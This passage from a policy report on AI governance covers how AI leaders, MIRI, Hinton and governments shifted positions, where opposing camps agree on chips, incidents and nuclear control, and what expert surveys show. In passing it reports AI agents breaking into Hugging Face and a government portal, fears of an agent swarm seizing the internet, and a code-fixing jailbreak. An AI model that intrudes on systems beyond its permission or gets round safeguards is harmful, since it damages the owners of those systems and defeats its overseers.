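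OpenAI's stated reason is that more capable models have become harder to monitor, which amounts to a new risk estimate. Its own agents had also broken into Hugging Face that summer. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared standards would place some of the same burden on its rivals, so the proposal also suits OpenAI's interests. ABC News noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that both companies released new models in the week or so after their first calls for pacing.

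Dario Amodei also moved away from mandatory testing and then back to it. In July 2023 he told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. By June 2025 he was asking for a federal transparency standard that would require companies to publish their testing plans, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In June 2026 he again wanted compulsory tests, this time with a government power to block releases, similar to the US aviation regulator's. He explained that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers, and that transparency had felt like "all that was possible".

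Amodei's support for slowing down was new. In September 2026, he wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

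Amodei's view of China has changed much less since he proposed the entente. In January 2026 he called for an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism and suggested treating some uses of AI as crimes against humanity. In September he described four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. But he still wanted tighter chip controls, and he told CBS that month that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). He has added common global standards to the entente without replacing it, and in November he still called a pause "infeasible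 and undesirable".

The obvious alternative explanation is money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If a company is two months ahead and every company halves its speed, its nearest rival needs four months to reach the leader's current position, so an equal slowdown protects whoever is in front. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei published his proposals for a law. The Business Times noted that the Democrats' midterm victories had made such a law more likely, which gave companies another reason to try to shape it.

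Some of Anthropic's conduct counts against this explanation. Besides delaying its next model, it moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work. That is a real sacrifice when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November.

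Zvi argues that Amodei has to believe careful engineering can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, years before he had a company to protect, so his warnings are probably sincere, but his confidence that a pause is unnecessary deserves more suspicion.

### Musk builds and Wang warns

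Elon Musk has asked for regulation more consistently than either of them. In 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, but he had registered his own company, X.AI, about two weeks before it was published. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this did not seem realistic, so he would build it.

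He says he changed his mind about whether a pause was feasible, but the dates weaken that explanation. He was preparing to compete before anyone had refused the pause. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so a pause would have held back OpenAI while a newcomer caught up. Self-interest therefore explains the change at least as well.

Self-interest does not explain everything Musk did, though. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the largest developers, probably including xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill, Amodei had mixed feelings about it, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two months later he wrote on X, without proposing any policy, that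 "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

Alexandr Wang's case shows why a test for changed positions needs to refer to a specific policy instrument. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. In March he co-wrote the paper on mutual deterrence, which advised every country against bidding for dominance. In June he became Meta's chief AI officer, after Meta invested $14.3 billion in his data company, Scale AI, according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*.

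On 22 November 2026 he posted an essay on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving." Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), the proof was still being checked, although independent mathematicians reportedly thought it almost certainly valid.

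Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will probably automate it and then improve themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement. He also criticised industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. He wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

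Wang had raised this concern before, since uncontrolled self-improvement was the main danger discussed in the 2025 paper. His rejection of inevitability sounds new, but he did not say what anyone should do differently. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to, Common Dreams reported.

In a later post, Wang cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and its signature of the White House accord. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had urged laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. That proposal is the closest Wang came to naming a policy instrument, but it would also suit a company that makes its money from billions of users, and it would place no obligations on states. Wang may have changed his mind, but his post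 does not establish a new position on international governance. Support from him or Meta for a law or treaty restricting self-improvement would establish one.

### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

In 2015 MIRI's main work was mathematical research on how to give an advanced AI safe goals. At the end of 2020 it said that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It changed strategy in 2023, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood it far better.

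MIRI had expected catastrophe by default for years, and its estimate of the danger had not changed much, but its view of what was feasible had. It now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that a political solution had become less hopeless because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction.

MIRI's later conduct matches this account. Its theoretical research team left in 2024 to work independently, and other staff wrote the draft treaty and the off-switch proposal. Some readers of the announcement objected that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. Admitting that its research had failed would be an odd way for MIRI to pursue attention and donations, though as a nonprofit it has an interest in both.

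### Hinton changes his forecast, then his remedy

Geoffrey Hinton, a Canadian-British computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. At first, this did not lead him to support a halt. He said he had not signed the pause letter because the Chinese would not stop if Americans did.

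In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By then he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity from 10% to between 10% and 20%. The change in the policy he supported may be smaller than it looks, because the statement didn't limit the prohibition to one country, which partly answers his 2023 objection. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported, he was warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

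Hinton has no obvious commercial reason to say this. But his resignation is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was 75, had said he was getting too old for technical work, and gave up far less than a 35-year-old researcher would have.

### Washington and London move away from common rules

The US government has changed the kind of international AI governance it supports, from voluntary common rules to none. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promising cooperation. A year later it hosted the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 it refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit, and that June it renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By September 2026 Trump was rejecting any global control of AI.

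US policy could change without anyone in Washington changing their mind, because voters replaced the president. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The four causes describe people better than governments. Self-interest may still have played a part, since technology investors such as Marc Andreessen backed Trump's campaign. But Musk also backed Trump the same summer he supported California's safety bill, so Trump's donors did not all want the same AI policy.

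The Trump administration has become more willing to regulate American AI companies, though its position on agreements with other states has not changed. It came to office promising fewer rules, but its directive of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. Parekh says the administration then restricted OpenAI's models too. Officials blamed a "jailbreak", a trick that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Zvi, in *AI #173*, the trick was to ask the model to fix some code, which could reveal the flaws that needed fixing. Three months later, Trump still rejected a slowdown.

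Britain's change is harder to judge. It hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the first national AI safety institute. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised a law for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by the end of 2025. It refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Later that week it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said bias and freedom of speech were outside its focus.

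The institute went on testing frontier models under a narrower remit, so the change was mostly in name. The lack of a law matters more than the renaming. Britain wanted American investment, and in September 2025 it signed a technology agreement with the United States while American companies promised to invest £31 billion. Its interest in that investment is a likely reason for the lack of a law, although the government may also have doubted that it could regulate companies based in California.

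Britain has promised to push for common standards during its G20 presidency in 2027, the same goal it had at Bletchley. It could choose whom to invite to Bletchley, but the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block even a voluntary text.

### Instruments change more than goals

| Actor | Earlier position | Later position | Date | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Licensing agency | No approval in advance | 2023 to 2025 | Interest |
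| Altman, OpenAI | No approval in advance | Capability limits agreed by developers | Late 2026 | Risk estimate, mixed with interest |
| Amodei | Transparency, no slowdown | Binding tests and pacing, entente kept | June to September 2026 | Risk estimate and feasibility |
| Musk | Pause | Build a rival, later back pacing | 2023 | Interest and feasibility |
| Wang | Mutual deterrence | No instrument named | November 2026 | No change established |
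| MIRI | Solve alignment | Halt by treaty | 2023, announced in 2024 | Feasibility |
| Hinton | No pause, since China would not join | Conditional ban on superintelligence | 2023 to 2025 | Risk estimate |
| US government | Voluntary common rules | No global rules | January 2025 | New president |
| UK government | Bletchley summit, promised domestic law | Common standards through the G20 | 2024 to 2026 | Interest, partly a new label |

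Altman and Amodei both asked for government checks on models in 2023, asked for less in 2025 and asked for more in 2026. Political convenience explains the 2025 change well, because Washington had turned against regulation, but it is a poor explanation for their shift in September 2026, when Trump still opposed regulation and the Democrats had not yet won Congress. Both men cited new risk estimates, which are a more believable reason for the September shift than for their proposals of 30 November, after the elections.

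MIRI and Hinton are the clearest cases of a move towards restraint without an obvious commercial gain. They are only two cases, though, and both were already unusually interested in the long-term future of AI.

These actors are famous partly because they changed position, so they cannot show which way opinion in general is moving. If 50 of 1,000 researchers became more worried about AI and 50 became less worried, overall opinion would not have shifted. But if journalists wrote about ten who became more worried, because an insider's warning is news, and only one who became less worried, most of the changes readers saw would be toward greater worry.

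People who kept their position get even less attention. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented from the calls for pacing in September 2026, as Parekh reported, and Yann LeCun has doubted language models for years. The table also includes no Chinese companies or officials, whose positions could have changed just as much without leaving dated statements to compare.

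## Where opposing camps agree

Opposing camps can work together without changing their positions. For example, a senator who wants to beat China and a campaigner who wants to stop AI development can support the same bill.

### Goals, instruments and words

Opposing camps can share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. At the Security Council, for example, France and Russia both wanted people to control AI but disagreed about who should write the rules. Camps can also support the same measure for different purposes, or agree only in wording, using the same terms to mean different things.

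The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so if an American diplomat and a campaigner for a ban both said that superintelligence must stay under human control, they might be talking about different kinds of AI.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in 1995 how people can keep agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the principle behind it. He called these "incompletely theorized agreements". Some people support a law protecting a rare plant because they think humans owe it to nature, and others because the plant might yield a medicine. They can vote together as long as nobody insists on one reason. But they have no shared principle to guide them when circumstances change. If chemists learn to make the medicine without the plant, those who supported the law for the medicine may lose interest.

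In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas urged people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about more extreme future harms to cooperate on AI policies that both groups could accept.

### Tracking chips

China hawks and pause campaigners both want to track advanced chips, the hawks so that smugglers can't deliver them to Chinese companies, and the campaigners because nobody can halt training without knowing where the chips are. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to do this, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place.

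By 30 November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add three export proposals to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year, according to The Business Times. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Another would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI back all three. A campaigner who hopes China will sign a treaty has a good reason to support the tracking but may hesitate over the other two, because Beijing sees such limits as hostile.

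Trump's view of the Blackwell ban is uncertain. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he has suggested that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced. The ban would expire before then. But he could change his mind at any time, while a ban in law would hold until Congress lifted it.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department separately announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies were using American chips through data centres in other countries. Tracking a chip's location can show that it is in Malaysia, but not that a company in Hangzhou is renting it.

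The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. That makes sense to someone who mainly distrusts China, but a halt would also have to cover an American company's data centre in Malaysia. The tracking proposal has a larger gap of the same kind, because the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Even perfect tracking of exports would miss most of what a halt would have to count.

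Pause campaigners and hawks would probably split over who could read the records of chip locations. To verify a treaty, the United States would have to tell China where American chips are. Pause campaigners want that disclosure, while hawks would see it as giving a rival a list of targets. The two groups can leave the question alone until someone seriously proposes such a treaty.

### Reporting incidents

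Support for incident reporting is even broader, ranging from Bengio and Amodei to Narayanan and Kapoor and Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Some want early warning of a loss of control, others want companies to learn from ordinary accidents, and officials want to know about threats to national security.

The camps would disagree about how to treat a company that reports an incident. In American aviation, pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and the regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A similar scheme for AI would probably uncover more incidents, because companies would have less to lose by admitting them. But it would be hard to combine with the criminal liability for executives that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants.

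They would also disagree about publication. Scientists need to compare incidents across companies, while security officials may want to keep the details secret because a good description of a break-in also helps the next attacker. A register could publish the type of failure quickly and withhold the technical details until companies had fixed the flaw. That would satisfy many people on both sides, though it wouldn't help much with a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

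### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have also agreed to report incidents to each other. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used those talks to press for an incident channel.

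Trump said on 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

The White House published its version of the outcome late the next day. According to the main sentence, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" related to super intelligence. They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni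 Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*.

China's government listed an "artificial intelligence dialogue" among eight outcomes of the visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*. Two months later, China's official English account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "artificial intelligence", so the agreement on a name seems to have changed little on the Chinese side.

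The US and Chinese governments agree more clearly on the limits of their dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the relationship as a whole had to respect each country's sovereignty and its choice of social system. Both statements suggest little willingness to accept foreign inspectors.

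Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He spoke of the dialogue as already established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

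It is unclear whether a formal AI round took place by the end of November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi asked for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no separate session on AI. China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of the new Board of Trade's first meeting. A formal AI round would probably have been announced too, so the leaders' conversation may have been the whole exchange.

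Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident under their September agreement, or what each would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

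If an American company's agent got into a Chinese university's server and copied files without damaging anything, Triolo's threshold would require Washington to call Beijing, but Chan's would not. If Beijing expected a call and found the intrusion by itself, it might conclude that the United States had hidden an attack. An unclear threshold could therefore cause the kind of misunderstanding that the channel is supposed to prevent.

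Triolo also said that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, since officials cannot share information they do not have. The other side must answer too, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal. His claim made the channel less effective, because American officials who assume that every incident is Chinese will use it to accuse more than to warn.

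A real emergency would test the dialogue most, but the dialogue could also fail because of a dispute over chips. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the licence rule of 16 November and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics. Beijing could suspend the dialogue in protest, though it did not do so when the leaders met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

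### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Nearly every camp can accept this rule. Leaders want to keep the decision for themselves, safety campaigners fear that a machine could make a mistake, and sovereigntists lose nothing because each state keeps command of its own weapons. Supporters of mutual deterrence need rivals who can stop a crisis from escalating.

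This agreement sets a goal, and it was easy to reach because no government had said it wanted to hand over the decision. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting goes further. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he said only that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that shoots down a missile before anyone can react would break the wider rule but probably not the narrower one.

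The narrower rule is also easy to satisfy on paper. If an officer approves an area and a swarm of 1,000 drones chooses its own targets there, a person has taken part in launching the operation, but nobody has chosen the people it kills. The Pentagon has a reason to prefer this reading, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

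Russia's position is less clear. Its joint declaration with China and the United States, issued in Shenzhen and reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which can reportedly transmit launch orders after an attack has killed the country's leaders. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack would have the strongest motive to let a machine retaliate. The rule is therefore weakest where one state thinks another could win by striking first, and a decisive lead in AI might create that fear.

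The partners could also split over what human control requires. In September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If AI had sorted all the evidence and shown him only a recommendation, he would have had less reason to doubt it, although the final judgement would still have been his. A campaigner may therefore want to keep AI out of early warning systems too, while a general may think that AI would have caught the error.

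### Fear of concentrated power

Accelerationists and safety advocates often say that AI could give too few people too much power. They agree only loosely on the goal of preventing this, because they fear different actors. Peter Thiel fears a world government, Yann LeCun fears a few companies, and China's government fears the United States. Many safety advocates fear whoever builds superintelligence first.

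Each camp's remedy also tends to give power to people another camp fears. Publishing model weights takes power from large companies but helps anyone who wants to misuse a model. A licensing agency restrains companies but gives officials the power that Thiel warns about. People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous can therefore still oppose each other's bills.

Protecting whistleblowers avoids most of this conflict because it gives little new authority to any office, and the camps agree on it even though they disagree about whom to fear. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as part of resilience, and MIRI's draft treaty promises whistleblowers asylum. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report dangers or violations.

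That agreement depends on who receives the whistleblower's report. A sovereigntist can support an engineer who tells Congress about a hidden training run, but might call the same engineer a spy for telling an international inspector. MIRI's treaty would protect whistleblowers mainly so that they could report to international inspectors.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, drew the widest public coalition. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry.

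The one-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists dangers from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so signatories can support the ban for different reasons.

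Of the two conditions for ending the prohibition, scientific consensus matters most to people who fear losing control of AI, and public support matters most to people who think a small elite is deciding everyone's future. Both conditions must be met before the prohibition can end, but meeting them doesn't commit signatories to ending it, so people who never want superintelligence can sign alongside people who want it in ten years.

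The statement leaves open who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would enforce it, and whether one country should start alone. It doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus or which public has to agree. If 70% of Americans supported a superintelligence project and 70% of Indians opposed it, both groups could claim that the statement supported their position. It also doesn't specify whether developers may train models that come close to superintelligence, which MIRI's draft treaty addresses with compute thresholds. Signing the statement is therefore a much weaker commitment than supporting that treaty.

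Since then, the signatories have not visibly united behind a bill or treaty. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing. The lead sponsors of the American bill to ban superintelligence, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, are both on the left. Left and right have cooperated more effectively to protect states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025, before the statement, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. That December, critics in both parties, including Bannon, helped keep a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. They needed to agree only that Congress should not stop states from acting, not on what the states should do.

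The signatories would probably split first over a treaty. Bannon has spent years attacking global institutions, while many of the scientists who signed think that only an international agreement could work. The signatories could also split if most scientists came to believe that developers could control superintelligence. Hinton might then accept it, but someone who signed to protect jobs or human dignity would have as much reason to oppose it as before.

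## What surveys of experts and elites show

The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence volunteered, so their names don't show what most scientists, officials or voters think. Surveys are better for that, but it matters whether the researchers asked for a preference, a forecast or an estimate of how likely a harm is.

Suppose that, of 100 diplomats surveyed, 80 expect no AI treaty with inspectors by 2035 and 70 would like one. At least 50 must then want a treaty they don't expect to get. A headline reporting only the 80 would make the diplomats look opposed to a treaty that most of them support.

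### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and an international network of similar institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, included a slider. At one end, all major countries would follow common AI rules with enforcement by 2035, and at the other, each would run its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% of respondents chose the fragmented half. The median answer was 29, where 100 means fully coherent rules.

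The ends of that scale are extreme, so someone who expected an incident channel, a few shared safety tests and rival national laws might well choose 29. The result shows that few respondents expect a strong common regime, but many may still expect limited agreements.

CFR also asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The largest group chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, over options that included the United Nations, the European Union, the United States with its close partners, and a coalition of developing countries. Respondents had to choose a driver even if they thought such a framework very unlikely, so the answer does not mean that they expect a deal. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call it "a dim prospect".

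CFR did not ask respondents what they want. It asked how likely a treaty with IAEA-style verification is to be in force by 2035. The closest it came to asking about preferences was having respondents rank four possible futures from most to least stabilising, but a person could think that a world run by two powers would be the most stable and still prefer a more equal one. The survey is useful evidence about feasibility, but it cannot show how many experts hold any of the positions in this report.

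More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent governance. In their shorter article, Brandt and Segal concluded from this that an accident is the most likely trigger for change. That goes further than the answers support, because CFR asked how much each of seven events would matter if it happened within three years, not which was most likely to bring change.

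The breach of the Australian government portal in the summer of 2026 was an early test, since it fits CFR's description of the event as an accident or security incident "with international repercussions". No government response came close to common rules with enforcement. But respondents may have imagined something worse, and the three years have barely begun.

The sample was also unusual. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% rated their knowledge of international relations highly, only 39% rated their technical knowledge of AI highly.

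Expectations about how many actors will be able to build frontier AI by 2035 differed widely by age. Overall, 54% of respondents expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to do so, and 46% expected only two or three. Only 32% of those aged 65 or older expected such concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration, making it the majority view. The disagreement matters because licensing and chip controls work best when there are few developers to monitor.

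Contrary to a common hope about treaties, about 43% of respondents thought a binding one would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents had in mind nuclear arms control, which limited the number of countries with the bomb. Supporters of UN governance, who want wider access to AI, would have to design a treaty that avoided such concentration.

### How much risk officials would accept

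The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed people who work on national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, paid for the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped design it. IST invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Respondents could claim $150 each. All were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

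The finding IST publicised most was that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and said how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the wealth and power that come with leading in AI. They chose from ranges, such as 1% to under 5%.

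Only 56 people gave definite answers for both the actual risk and the acceptable risk. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the actual risk than for the acceptable risk, nine chose the same range, and 22 chose a lower one. The 61% combines the first two groups, a total of 34 people, who are less than a third of everyone who completed the survey. The nine matching answers are ambiguous, since someone who picked 1% to under 5% twice might have meant an actual risk of 1% and an acceptable risk of 4%. Only the first group, 45% of the 56, clearly put the actual risk above the acceptable risk.

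*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gave the 61% without the smaller denominator. It also said that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median estimate of how likely that is, not the share of respondents who expect it. If 100 people each thought there was a 33% chance of rain, the median would be 33%, but nobody would expect rain.

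Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. About 87% put it at 10% or more, but only 26% gave a catastrophe by 2050 a chance that high, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of these officials must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people. Campaigners for a halt usually treat loss of control as leading to mass deaths, so someone who doubts that link could share their fear of losing control and still reject a halt.

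AI researchers have given higher figures for extinction, though the questions differed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. One version of the question also covered the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which would raise the estimates. An MIT-led survey of 272 experts, published in June 2026, was about which risks to prioritise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that those experts put information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI over the next five years.

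IST's respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field. About 39% were confident that they would, and 39% were sceptical. The question matters a great deal for conditional positions, because a plan to build controls now and use them later depends on those signs coming first.

In the same survey, nearly all respondents thought people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted a red line against AI starting military actions that could escalate between states. Fewer supported red lines against lethal systems that act without human authorisation (56%) and against AI in mass surveillance (52%). A government could adopt any of these as its own military rule, so these results do not show support for a treaty.

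The strongest evidence about agreements between rivals comes from a survey of 42 specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 72% of them wanted confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Respondents were also sceptical that norms and diplomacy would reduce the risk. The two views are compatible, because a state gives up little by telling a rival how a system works, and doing so could prevent a misunderstanding even if the rival cannot be trusted to keep a promise.

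*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's view that this group had been very difficult to reach. That makes the survey valuable, but 239 of the people IST invited did not complete it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that the sample may include too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. In the extreme case, if none of the 239 would have given a catastrophe a 10% chance, the share who did would fall from 26% to about 8%. The true figure for this community is probably between the two. The survey also closed before the public learned of the summer's break-ins, which may since have made some respondents more worried.

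### Making people choose between rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made survey respondents choose between safety, innovation and international cooperation, because people asked directly about each can say yes to all three. The polling company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults for the survey in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries.

The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each about the workplace, policing and war. Every proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

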